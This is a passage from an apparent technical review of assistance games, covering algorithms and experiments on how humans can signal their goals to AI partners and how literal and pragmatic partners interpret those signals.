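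5. It discards plans that other plans make redundant, then moves one step further back. At the beginning of the game, it averages each plan's values over the partner's starting belief and picks the plan with the highest average.

Their main example is a cooking game. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or a tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. She cannot say which. At each step, each player can prepare one unit of any ingredient or do nothing. They earn 1 if they end up with exactly the ingredients for the meal she wants, and 0 otherwise.

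Suppose they have two steps, the fewest in which they can make either meal. Consider a plan in which the partner first prepares meat, which both meals need. If it sees the human prepare tomatoes in the first step, it prepares tomatoes in the second. Otherwise it prepares bread. Ignoring discounting, the human's first action is worth:

| Human's first action | Partner's next action | Value if she wants a sandwich | Value if she wants soup |
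|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Meat | Bread | 0 | 0 |
| Tomatoes | Tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | Bread | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm takes the highest value in each column. Both are 1, so the plan earns 1 whichever meal the human wants. The standard method would have tried the plan with all 16 rules that assign one of four actions to each of two meals. With ten possible meals, it would have to try more than a million rules, while the new method would need a table with 40 values.

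The human doesn't need the partner's belief to calculate her best action, because the plan already specifies how the partner will respond. Tomatoes are a good way to signal soup under this plan because the partner responds to them by making soup.

Malik and colleagues prove that the new update still finds the optimal pair of policies. Because the players share a payoff, the partner plan that scores highest when paired with the human's best response to it must belong to the optimal pair. The update reduces the time and memory for each step by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|. In the example with five actions per player and ten possible goals, the algorithm chooses among 5 actions at each step instead of about 49 million.

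The update can also handle a human who makes mistakes if step 4 replaces the highest Q with an average of Q over all her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. If she is Boltzmann-rational, for example, these probabilities depend on Q, and she still takes the partner's reactions into account. A later section covers Malik and colleagues' tests of the resulting partners with humans who behaved in other ways.

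### Speed and behaviour in the cooking game

Malik and colleagues compared the two updates by timing an exact solver with each of them. With two ingredients, the times were:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

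With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster. Adding ingredients makes the problem harder for both methods than adding recipes does, because each ingredient gives the human another action and a partner plan must include a reply to every action she can take. With three ingredients, the standard solver had not found a solution after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

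For larger games, they added the update to two approximate solvers. One, PBVI, calculates values only for a sample of beliefs. After an hour on a game with five ingredients, the standard version had found only a plan with a value of 0, while the modified version found the best possible value in games with up to seven ingredients. The other solver, POMCP, estimates values by simulating many plays of the game. With four ingredients and four recipes, it reached an average value of 0.63 with the modified update and 0.43 without it. These results varied by about 0.2 either way, so this comparison is less decisive than the timings. The largest cooking game they solved had about 10^10 states.

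Another test used a game in which a human and a Mars rover take turns choosing where the rover goes, and only the human knows which rocks are worth sampling. On a 5 × 5 grid with four rocks, the standard solvers ran out of memory when the rover could take more than one step per turn. The modified solver handled two-step turns in less than two hours.

In the solutions to the cooking game, the human deliberately signals which recipe she wants. In the two-recipe game with bread, meat and tomatoes, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing on her first turn if she wants a sandwich. Malik and colleagues point out that waiting makes no sense for someone cooking alone, but preparing an ingredient would be more likely than waiting to confuse the human's partner.

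A human who ignores her partner makes the game much harder for the partner. She is equally likely to start with any of the three ingredients if she wants soup, and with bread or meat if she wants a sandwich. If she prepares bread, the partner's belief that she wants a sandwich rises from 50% to only (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%. If one step is left, the pair now needs either one more unit of bread or two of tomatoes, and the partner cannot keep both meals possible. In simulations with three ingredients, pairs in which the human ignored the partner failed to make the right recipe up to half of the time, while the jointly optimal pair always succeeded.

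One player can also wait for a step without preventing the sandwich, because the pair can prepare four units in two steps and a sandwich needs only three. The table above shows that bread would work equally well as a signal if the partner treated everything except tomatoes as a request for a sandwich. The pair needs the human to reserve tomatoes for soup and always start with them when she wants it. The next section explains Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's much faster algorithm for games in which the human can signal every goal without losing any reward.

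Assistance games remain hard to solve in general with the modified update. The partner's belief can take infinitely many values, and planning over beliefs is hard even for a single agent. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still consider the computation too slow for a robot that has to decide what to do while someone is working next to it.

### An approximate rule for demonstrations

A human who only wants to give a good demonstration can use a simpler method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose one for cases where the reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is something measurable about a state, such as how close the robot is to a charging point, and θ contains the weight of each feature. If τ is a path that the human could demonstrate, let φ(τ) be the total of each feature along it. The human should choose the path that maximises

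φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The terms have the following meanings:

- φ(τ)ᵀθ is the reward she collects on the path: each feature total times its weight, added up.
- φ_θ is the list of feature totals that the partner would expect, on average, from someone with her θ.
- ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖² measures how far her path is from that expectation. It is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.
- η sets how much reward she will give up to bring her path closer to the expected totals. If η = 0, she gives the isolation-optimal demonstration.

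The rule relies on the fact that some IRL methods give the learner a policy with the same feature totals as the behaviour it saw. To teach such a learner the right policy, the human can show it the right totals. But the expected totals are an average over many possible paths, and she can demonstrate only one. The most rewarding path may have totals very different from the average.

To take a made-up example, suppose a demonstration lasts ten steps and there are two good places on a map. Each step at A earns 1 and each step at B earns 0.8. For this θ, the partner expects six steps at A and four at B. The human can stay at A the whole time, or spend five steps at A, two travelling and three at B:

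| Path | Reward | Squared distance | Score if η = 0.05 | Score if η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 10 | 32 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| Visit A and B | 7.4 | 2 | 7.3 | 7.0 |

The human visits both places if η is above about 0.087. She gives up 2.6 in reward to show the partner that B is valuable too.

The rule is fast because it doesn't compute what the partner will do after the demonstration. For the same reason, it penalises even those differences in the feature totals that would not change any of the partner's later actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the right measure would be regret, the reward that the partner loses because it has to infer θ, but they use the squared distance because regret takes too long to compute.

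### The grid navigation experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated navigation task. In the first half of the task, the human steers a robot around a grid, starting from the middle. In the second half, the robot starts from a random position and has to collect reward by itself. The reward comes from 3 or 10 features, each strongest at a particular point on the grid and fading with distance. Both players know where these points are, but only the human knows how good or bad each feature is.

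A program simulated the humans in this experiment, generating demonstrations with either the isolation-optimal policy or the approximate rule, with η chosen beforehand by cross-validation. The robot used *maximum-entropy IRL*, which assumes that people are more likely to take a path the more reward it earns. This is similar to Boltzmann rationality, but for whole paths. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 reward parameters at random and tried both kinds of demonstration with each.

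In the illustrated example, the demonstration that is optimal in isolation goes directly to the best spot and stays there. The robot learns where that spot is and almost nothing else, which is a problem if it later starts on the other side of the grid. The informative demonstration visits both areas of high reward, so the robot learns much more about the rewards across the grid.

They used three measures:

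- the robot's regret in the second half, compared with a robot that knows θ
- the difference between the paths that the inferred and the true rewards would lead to, measured by KL divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions
- the distance between the inferred and the true rewards across the grid

The informative demonstrations did better on all three measures, with F above 962 and p below 0.0001 each time. F compares the variation that the type of demonstration explains with the variation it leaves unexplained, and would be around 1 if the type made no difference. Values this large show that the two kinds of demonstration differ reliably, but they don't measure how much they differ. On the second and third measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take to mean that a simpler reward is easier to teach.

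None of the measures subtracts the reward that the human gave up during the demonstration. The experiment therefore shows that the rule teaches this kind of robot better, but not whether the pair received more reward in total. No people took part, so it also doesn't show whether real people would demonstrate this way.

#### Why the robot should expect some mistakes

In maximum-entropy IRL, the parameter λ sets how close to optimal the robot assumes the human to be. At λ = 0 the robot assumes she acts at random, and as λ increases, the assumed behavior approaches optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied λ for a robot learning from informative demonstrations and found that regret was lowest at intermediate values.

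A robot that expects the human to act randomly learns nothing from her behaviour, because it thinks every path is equally likely whatever she wants. Many different reward functions have the same best path, so a robot that expects her to act perfectly can't tell them apart, and she has no way to show it which one is hers.

In the berry-bush game from the previous section, the partner could learn from a visit to the middle bush only because it allowed for mistakes. A partner that expected perfection would give that visit zero probability wherever the good bush was, so updating by Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero. A robot designed for people who teach should therefore expect some noise in their actions, even if they are very consistent.

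### AssistanceZero and larger games

The exact methods cannot handle games like the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues. Each player there has more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment, and a single rule for the human would need an entry for every possible house plan. To make the problem manageable, they use a fixed model of the human's behavior instead of computing her policy, and look for the partner's best response to it. The game then becomes a POMDP in which the partner is the only decision-maker, so there are no such rules to search.

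Even this was too hard for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong and lost a point, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PPO was struggling to use a noisy reward to learn both what the human wants and what to do about it at the same time.

Their algorithm, *AssistanceZero*, separates the two. It is based on AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a tree search that simulates possible continuations. The search requires the reward for each move and what happens next, but the assistant knows neither because both depend on a house plan it can't see. AssistanceZero therefore also trains the network to predict the human's next action and the probability of each type of block in each cell of the finished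 house. The search uses these predictions to simulate the rest of the game.

In tests on houses that it had not seen in training, with a human model based on imitating real players, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human model | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
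| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well in this test when it used the network without the search, so its advantage over PPO comes from training and not from extra computation during play.

Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a study with 16 people, who each built a house alone and with three assistants. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

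#### Whether its human plans to inform

The human model in AssistanceZero does not plan to inform the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models and chose one that combines imitation with planning. They trained the imitation part on 18 sessions of five people building houses, with a human assistant in half of the sessions. The planning part uses a tree search to find rewarding actions that resemble what those people did. The search assumes that the other player will do nothing, so it can't find any benefit in teaching. If the people in the sessions acted informatively, the model may have learned to imitate some of that behavior, but it never calculates whether an informative action is worthwhile.

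The trained assistant nonetheless learns well from what people do. If it builds a wall too high and the human removes one of the extra blocks, the assistant removes the others. But removing a wrong block earns a point anyway, so even a human who ignored the assistant would have reason to remove one.

Laidlaw and colleagues let the human's policy depend only on the state and θ, and cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. But in that paper's result, the policy can also depend on the partner's belief. A human who ignores that belief can't stop teaching once the partner has understood, unless the state happens to show this.

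Two later projects also use simulated people without computing what they should teach. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper keeps a probability for each goal that a person might have. The simulated person plans using shortest-path distances to her own targets, and in evaluation she takes a random action 15% of the time. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies training language-model assistants with simulated users, and reports that such projects consistently use another language model as the user. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a similar approach for applying assistance games to chatbots. A model playing a user may well give helpful hints, since the people whose writing it learned from often do, but it would again be imitating people.

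For large games, researchers can compute a good response to a given human, but they can't yet compute the informative policy the human should use in return. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say Malik's and Laidlaw's algorithms perform well in practice, but learning to play assistance games in a provably optimal way remains an open problem. They also prove a hardness result for repeated games, which a later section covers.

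The next step could be to train the human's policy against the finished assistant, then retrain the assistant, and so on. Woodward and colleagues trained both players together on their small grid. But two programs that learn only from each other may settle on signals that no real person would use. Laidlaw and colleagues had a related problem with the two human models they trained purely to earn reward. These models built houses much faster than people do and predicted people's actions poorly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst.

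## Choosing how the partner interprets an action

The exact methods in the previous section compute both policies together, so the partner knows the rule behind each of the human's actions. A robot that helps a person it has never met does not know her rule, so its designer must decide which one to assume. The assumed rule supplies P(a | θ) in Bayes' rule.

In an assistance game, an action can be interpreted literally or pragmatically, just as words can. For example, "Avery ate some of the cookies" would still be true if Avery had eaten all of them. Listeners usually conclude that a few are left, because a speaker who knew they were all gone would have said "all". A literal listener considers only what "some" can mean, while a pragmatic listener also considers what the speaker could have said instead. *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023) models inferences of this kind.

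### The levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build the pragmatic interpretation up in four steps:

1. The *isolated human* chooses actions by what they would earn her if she worked alone. She is Boltzmann-rational, with parameter β^H.
2. The *literal partner* assumes that it is watching an isolated human. It uses her policy as P(a | θ), updates its belief, and favours the reply with the highest expected reward. It is Boltzmann-rational too, with its own parameter β^R.
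3. The *informative human* predicts what the literal partner would believe and do after each action she could take. She values an action by what the pair would earn, averaged over the partner's possible replies.
4. The *pragmatic partner* assumes that it is watching an informative human, and uses her policy as P(a | θ).

Only the informative human and the pragmatic partner need to be real. The other two can exist only in their reasoning. The human models her partner as literal, and the pragmatic partner models her as doing so.

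Authors number these levels differently, and the labels can mislead. In Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, R1 is the pragmatic partner, but in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's paper it is the literal one. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), which is about teaching by examples, starts counting at the learner:

| Player | Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | Milli and Dragan | *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* |
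|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated human | H0 | H0 | – |
| Literal partner | R1 | R0 | Level 0 |
| Informative human | H2 | H1 | Level 1 |
| Pragmatic partner | R3 | R1 | Level 2 |

The chain could continue with a human who anticipates the pragmatic partner, and so on. In theory, as Milli and Dragan point out, the pair never does worse by going deeper as long as both players do it, but it may not do better. In the paperclips game, for example, a literal and a pragmatic partner reply to the human the same way, so the partner gains nothing from the last step.

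### The pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) look for a pair of policies that one more step of reasoning would leave unchanged, instead of stopping the chain at a chosen level. Without a stopping point, the robot needs a belief about θ, the human needs a belief about that belief, the robot needs a belief about the human's belief, and so on. The imagined coordinator of the previous section avoids this regress, but only if both players are rational and can agree on everything in advance. Fisac and colleagues consider neither assumption safe when one player is a person.

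In their solution, the human is Boltzmann-rational, and the value of an action is Q(a; θ), the total reward the pair can expect if she takes it, including the effect of any change in the robot's behavior after seeing it. The robot uses the resulting probabilities P(a | θ) to update its beliefs with Bayes' rule. The definition is circular because Q depends on the robot's updated beliefs, which depend on P, which in turn depends on Q. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the game, searching at each step for values and beliefs that are consistent with each other.

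The idea comes from a model of teaching by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, in which the teacher wants the learner to believe the right hypothesis. In the model by Fisac and colleagues, the human wants reward, so she teaches only to the extent that a better-informed robot would earn more of it. She has to estimate the robot's belief because she can't see it. The randomness in her policy also represents errors in that estimate.

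In their kitchen example, a human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and toasted bread. The soup needs its tomatoes puréed, and the salad needs chopped spinach. Either player can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. On her second turn, the human waits. A pragmatic robot infers she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to add spinach and confirm the robot's belief. A literal robot, in this version, assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe. If she wanted salad, she could then leave the spinach to the robot, so waiting is poor evidence against salad, and the robot never works out what she wants. The human does the same thing in both cases, so the failure comes entirely from the robot's interpretation.

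They also computed how often a pair would cook the right dish when there are four recipes and the robot starts with no idea which one the human wants:

| Human's rationality | Isolated human and literal robot | Equilibrium pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the human makes so many mistakes that neither pair does well. At β = 2.5, the equilibrium pair does about as well as a literal robot paired with a human who never makes mistakes.

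The two columns differ in both the human and the robot, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from interpretation alone. The human in the equilibrium is, by construction, the one the robot expects, and no people took part. Like the exact solvers in the previous section, the method is too slow for most real tasks.

### A literal partner that the human cannot correct

The block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac is small enough to follow every step of the chain. The first section used it to show how a literal partner can end up building the wrong shape. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player places one more, the human first. Goal A needs both blocks at the side. Goal B, the L, needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns the pair 1 and each wrong one loses 1:

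| Human's block, then partner's | Reward if the goal is A | Reward if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Let b be the partner's initial belief in A. The first section worked out what a literal partner believes after a side placement when b is 1/4. For any b, the same calculation gives a belief in A of

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

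Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because no assumption about the human's rationality can raise the belief above it. The partner finishes A only if its belief in A is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3. With b = 0.2, the ceiling is 1/3, so the pair builds the L whatever the human does.

A ceiling of this kind appears whenever every good action for one goal is also a good action for another. If k actions are equally good for A, and those k are among m that are equally good for B, a belief b in A can rise to at most mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). This ceiling rises with m, because someone pursuing B is less likely to choose an action that suits A when B allows many others. If B had ten equally good openings instead of two, a side placement would raise a belief of 0.2 to about 0.71. If the two goals have exactly the same good actions, the belief doesn't change. This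 happens with the first block in this game, since every shape starts with a block on the ground.

### How the pragmatic partner escapes the ceiling

The pragmatic partner also starts from the literal partner's belief, but only to work out how an informative human would act given that belief. In this example, b = 0.2 and the imagined literal partner's rationality is β^R = 1.

After a side placement, the literal partner believes A with probability 1/3. It expects 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 from putting its block at the side and 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 from putting it on top, so at β^R = 1 it chooses the side 34% of the time. After a top placement, it is certain of B. It then expects 2 from the side and 0 from the top, and chooses the top 12% of the time.

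The informative human can now value her two actions. If she wants A, a side placement earns 2 when the partner also chooses the side and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.68. The other values follow in the same way:

| Human's action | Value if she wants A | Value if she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A human who wants A should choose the side, as she would in isolation. A human who wants B was indifferent in isolation, but now prefers the top, because a side placement would leave the literal partner unsure which she wants, and it might act as if she wanted A. A pragmatic partner that sees a side placement can therefore conclude that she wants A, since she would have chosen the top if she wanted B. Listeners infer "not all" from "some" in the same way.

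If the human is perfectly rational, the pragmatic partner's belief in A rises from 0.2 to 1. The partner doesn't need to be certain to do the right thing. Its belief reaches 0.71 when β^H = 5, and it passes 1/2 once β^H is above about 2.7. The literal partner's belief never exceeds 1/3, however rational it thinks the human is.

The starting belief determines whether the partner has to be pragmatic. If each partner always picks the reply it thinks best, the pairs earn on average:

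| Pair | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated human, literal partner | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Informative human, literal partner | 1.6 | 2 |
| Informative human, pragmatic partner | 2 | 2 |

At b = 0.5, the human can solve the problem by herself. The literal partner takes a side placement as evidence for A, so she only has to avoid the side when she wants the L. At b = 0.2, nothing she does helps with a literal partner, and the pair always fails when the goal is A.

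Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore call the pragmatic partner *corrigible*, meaning that the human can correct it and get the shape she wants, whatever it believed at the start. This depends on the human acting informatively. Milli and Dragan argue that a literal partner is the safer choice when nobody knows whether she does. A later section covers this disagreement.

### Signals that cost nothing

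In the block-building game, the human loses no reward by being informative. If the partner knew the goal, the pair could earn 2 whether it was A or B. They can still earn 2 after a side placement if the goal is A, and after a top placement if the goal is B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this property *zero-cost pedagogy*. It holds when, for every goal, the pair can earn as much after the human's signal as they could have if the partner had known the goal from the start.

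In the paperclips game, by contrast, the human with θ = 0.49 had to give up 0.02 to inform her partner.

The definition compares her action with what the team could achieve, so an action can be free even if it would be a mistake for someone working alone. In the cooking game of Malik and colleagues, waiting as a signal that she wants a sandwich is free if there is no discounting.

#### The one-round theorem

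An assistance game is *action-separable* if the informative human's best actions for one goal are never among her best actions for another, and all of these actions are free in the sense above. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in such a game the informative human and the pragmatic partner form an optimal equilibrium. One round of best responses is enough to reach it, with the human responding to the literal partner and the pragmatic partner responding to her, and further rounds would not improve the result.

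No action is best for two goals, so the partner knows θ after seeing one action. That action gives up no reward, so the players can still earn as much as if both had known θ from the start. No pair of policies can earn more than that under any goal, so this pair of policies is optimal. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, because the players share a payoff and any gain would mean that a better pair of policies exists.

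The argument also justifies a shortcut in their calculation. They value an action by assuming the partner will know θ from the next step on. This assumption is too optimistic in most games, because the partner stays uncertain for a while, but it holds exactly in action-separable games.

#### The algorithm

The theorem leads to an algorithm that they call Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response. Given a state, a starting belief and a value for β^R, it goes through these steps:

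1. Find the isolated human's best actions for each goal.
2. For each action the human could take, compute the literal partner's belief and the probabilities of its replies.
3. Use these probabilities to value each human action under each goal.
4. List the best actions for each goal. If any action appears on two lists, stop and report that the game is not action-separable.
5. Check that each listed action still allows the pair to earn the full reward of an informed pair. If one doesn't, stop and report the same.
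6. Otherwise, return the lists. The human takes an action from the list for her goal, and the partner looks up which list the action is on and then acts as if it had known the goal from the beginning.

The running time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for one player times the number for the other. With ten goals and five actions per player, there are 250 combinations, compared with about 49 million options at every step for the coordinator in the previous section. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe the whole procedure as no harder than planning for a partner that already knows the goal.

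The algorithm is fast, but it gives no policy when a game fails the test. Every goal needs at least one action of its own, so no game with more goals than human actions can pass. The Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues is far outside the class of games that pass, and so is the paperclips game, which has three human actions for infinitely many values of θ.

### The role of the noisy literal partner

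Escaping the ceiling depends on the assumption that the literal partner sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it always picks the reply it thinks best, and b is 0.2. It then builds the L whatever the human does. If she wants A, both of her actions are worth 0, and if she wants the L, both are worth 2. She has no reason to prefer either action, so a pragmatic partner can't infer anything about her goal from the one she takes.

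The isolated human and the error-free literal partner are already in equilibrium here. They earn 1.6 instead of 2, but neither can improve on this alone, so a chain of best responses that starts there may never leave. The partner's mistakes let the chain leave. A literal partner that has just seen a side placement and still thinks A is possible is more likely to put its own block at the side by accident than one that is certain of the L. This gives the human a slight reason to choose the side when she wants A and avoid it when she wants B.

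How slight the reason can be depends on β^R. With b = 0.2, the formulas of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give:

| β^R of the imagined literal partner | Advantage of side if she wants A | Advantage of top if she wants B | β^H at which the pragmatic partner's belief in A passes 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.87 | 0.07 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 545 |

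If the literal partner is nearly random, it hardly responds to what the human does, so a human who wants the L has little reason to avoid the side. If the partner is nearly perfect, it almost never makes the helpful mistake, and β^H has to grow exponentially with β^R to compensate. This second problem doesn't arise for b above 1/3, because even an error-free literal partner then responds to the human's signal.

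The theorem still holds because Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the human become perfectly rational faster than the literal partner does, so she always acts on the remaining difference, however small. The robot doesn't have to make mistakes, because β^R describes an imaginary partner, and a designer can set it to 1. But the real human then has to behave as if she had made a similar calculation, and a person may not notice a difference of 0.44, let alone one of 0.003. They tested their method only by computing beliefs for different values of b, β^H and β^R. They had no participants, so their tests don't show whether someone who wants an L would start at the top.

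They also leave out some things that people might do, such as placing a block far away from the others. They suggest that a partner that saw this would typically lose confidence in its model and choose not to act.

### When one action narrows down the goal

If one action is best for several goals, it rules out some of the other goals but doesn't show which of the several the human has. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this *split leverage* and leave it to future work, along with a multi-step version of their algorithm. Suppose the block-building game had a third goal that also required a side placement. After seeing a side placement, the pragmatic partner could rule out the L, but it would need another action to tell the remaining two goals apart. The human would have to plan both signals together.

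The equilibrium of Fisac and colleagues doesn't guarantee a separate signal for every goal either. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) argues that if a human always takes the action with the highest value for her goal, two goals can lead to the same action. It proposes instead to coordinate the choices for all goals at once, so that each goal tends to get its own action.

Most signals are probably partial. In *Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 80 pairs of people rearranged coloured blocks between rooms. One person, the principal, had a secret goal from a set of 48, and the other, the helper, could move a block or pass. In one layout, a principal who had to get all the blue blocks into room C had two equally useful first moves. Moving a blue block straight there was consistent with 6 goals, while uncovering another blue block was consistent with 12. Across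 the games, principals' useful first moves tended to rule out more goals than useful moves picked at random (p = 0.002). So people seem to favour the more informative move when it is just as useful. But even the more informative move in this example left six possible goals, and helpers passed on more than 40% of their first turns. Kumar and Steyvers think the helpers were waiting for more evidence, though some may not have known which goals were possible.

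In tasks like these, a partner may be able to become pragmatic without explicit levels of reasoning. Laidlaw and colleagues report that their Minecraft assistant learned to understand pragmatic communication, although nobody programmed a chain of reasoning into it. It may have learned this from its human model, which partly imitated real players.

### Which equilibrium to expect

A pragmatic partner needs the human to use the code it expects, but many games, including the brewing game, have several codes that would work equally well. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human presses a blue or a red button to make a robot fetch a blue or a red object, and either pairing of buttons with objects is an equilibrium. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the simplest game of this kind, which has two states, two messages, and two perfect ways to pair them. If the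 two players choose different pairings, they get everything wrong.

People often solve such problems with what the economist Thomas Schelling called a *focal point*, a solution that stands out to everyone. Two people who have to meet but forgot to set a time may both turn up at noon. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that isolation-optimal behaviour can serve as a focal point in the block-building game. Both players can work out what someone would do alone without discussing it. If both then reason from that starting point, they reach the same code.

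The payoffs in that game also help, because the reverse code is a bad one. If the human put her block on top to signal A, the pair could then get a payoff of at most 0. The poor equilibrium in which the partner always builds the L is still possible, but the chain of reasoning gives the players a way to avoid it.

Linguists use literal meaning as the starting point in the same way. *Explaining vague language* (2024) shows how a model in which speakers and listeners take turns responding to each other, starting from what the words mean, selects one pair of strategies among many. Jacob and colleagues warn that the result can depend heavily on the starting policy and on when the process stops. Their own method searches directly for a pair of policies that communicates well, with a penalty for departing from the words' default meanings. On four tasks in which people had judged what a speaker was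 referring to, its predictions correlated at 0.96 with those judgements, compared with 0.74 for a purely literal listener. The best-known turn-taking model reached 0.95, so the two methods are hard to tell apart on this evidence.

Artificial agents that train together have the problem in a more extreme form. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) study Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves develop private conventions, for example that a hint about a card's colour also means the card is safe to play. These conventions work very well until a program meets a partner with different ones. In their method, each program interprets past actions as if they came from a fixed starting policy, but plans for a future in which everyone uses the new policy. They prove that, for a given starting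 policy and amount of noise, this leads to exactly one new policy, so programs that train separately will still match. Repeating the process with the new policy as the starting point adds one level of reasoning each time.

Their usual starting policy is random play. In an assistance game, the first partner would then ignore the human, since random actions are unrelated to θ. In the block-building game, the next partner in the chain could still learn the same code as before, because the human's better placement still depends on what she wants. If b = 0.2 and the first partner ignores her signal but has β^R = 1, a human who wants A gets 0.46 from a side placement and −0.24 from a top placement. If she wants B, the values are 1.54 and 1.76.

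Neither starting point works for the two buttons. Pressing a button earns nothing by itself, so the isolated human is equally likely to press either one, whatever she wants. The literal partner therefore learns nothing from her choice, the informative human has no reason to prefer a button, and further steps of reasoning change nothing. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that getting rid of arbitrary conventions doesn't tell agents what to coordinate on if several options are still symmetrical. It gives them a signal from the situation, which is what both of them are attending to. People would presumably choose between the buttons by colour. A robot can do the same only if its designer builds the association in, or if it learns from people that blue usually means blue.

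## Testing whether people act informatively

A pragmatic partner does well only if people choose their actions to inform it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people do this by giving two groups the same tasks and private knowledge. One group only had to do each task, while the other had to show it to someone who didn't know what was rewarded.

### Routes to a goal

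In the first experiment, 60 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, moved around an on-screen grid with three possible goals, marked %, & and #. Each goal was correct in three of the nine trials. The doing group read a line such as "The reward is at location &" and earned a bonus for reaching the correct goals. The showing group read "Show your partner that the reward is at location &", and their bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

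A player can reach & by going up and then right, or right and then up. Someone heading for # might also start by going right, so going up first makes it clearer that the goal is &. One route to % is more informative in the same way. On average, the showing group took the informative route to these two goals in 1.82 of 3 trials (61%), and the doing group in 1.05 (35%), a significant difference (p < 0.001).

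The showing group also swerved more often on the way to #, which the researchers' model had not predicted. The researchers suggest that people swerved to signal that they were heading "directly" for #.

People chose the clearer route even though entering the goal square reveals the goal anyway. But this route was no longer than the other one, so the signal required no detour. Even so, the showing group took the other route about four times in ten.

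### A model of showing

Ho and colleagues' model of showing is built like the informative human in the previous section, who predicts what a literal observer would believe after each thing she could do. Here she chooses among whole paths, and picks each with probability proportional to

(the observer's belief in the true reward function)^α.

At α = 0 she picks at random, and as α grows she gets closer to always picking the most informative path. Her own reward doesn't appear in the formula, so this is a model of pure teaching.

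A made-up example shows how α works. A grid has two rows and three columns, with the start in the middle of the bottom row, goal X in the top left corner and goal Y in the top right. Someone doing the task for X goes left or up first with probability 45% each, and right by mistake 10% of the time. When she is next to a goal, she enters it 90% of the time if it is hers and 5% of the time if it isn't. If both goals are equally likely at first, the two short paths to X compare like this:

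| Path | Probability if the goal is X | Probability if the goal is Y | Observer's belief in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up | 0.405 | 0.005 | 98.8% |
| Up, then left | 0.405 | 0.0225 | 94.7% |

Someone doing the task takes these two paths equally often. Someone showing the task, if choosing between the same two paths, would go left first 51% of the time at α = 1, 70% at α = 20 and 98% at α = 100. The preference is weak at low α because the observer is nearly certain after either path.

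### Teaching which colours are safe

The second experiment is closer to an assistance game. Another 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe, worth 0, or dangerous, worth −2, which makes eight possible reward functions. Participants earned 2 cents per point. Everyone first practised with all eight reward functions, learning which colours were safe by trial and error and then using that knowledge on a new grid.

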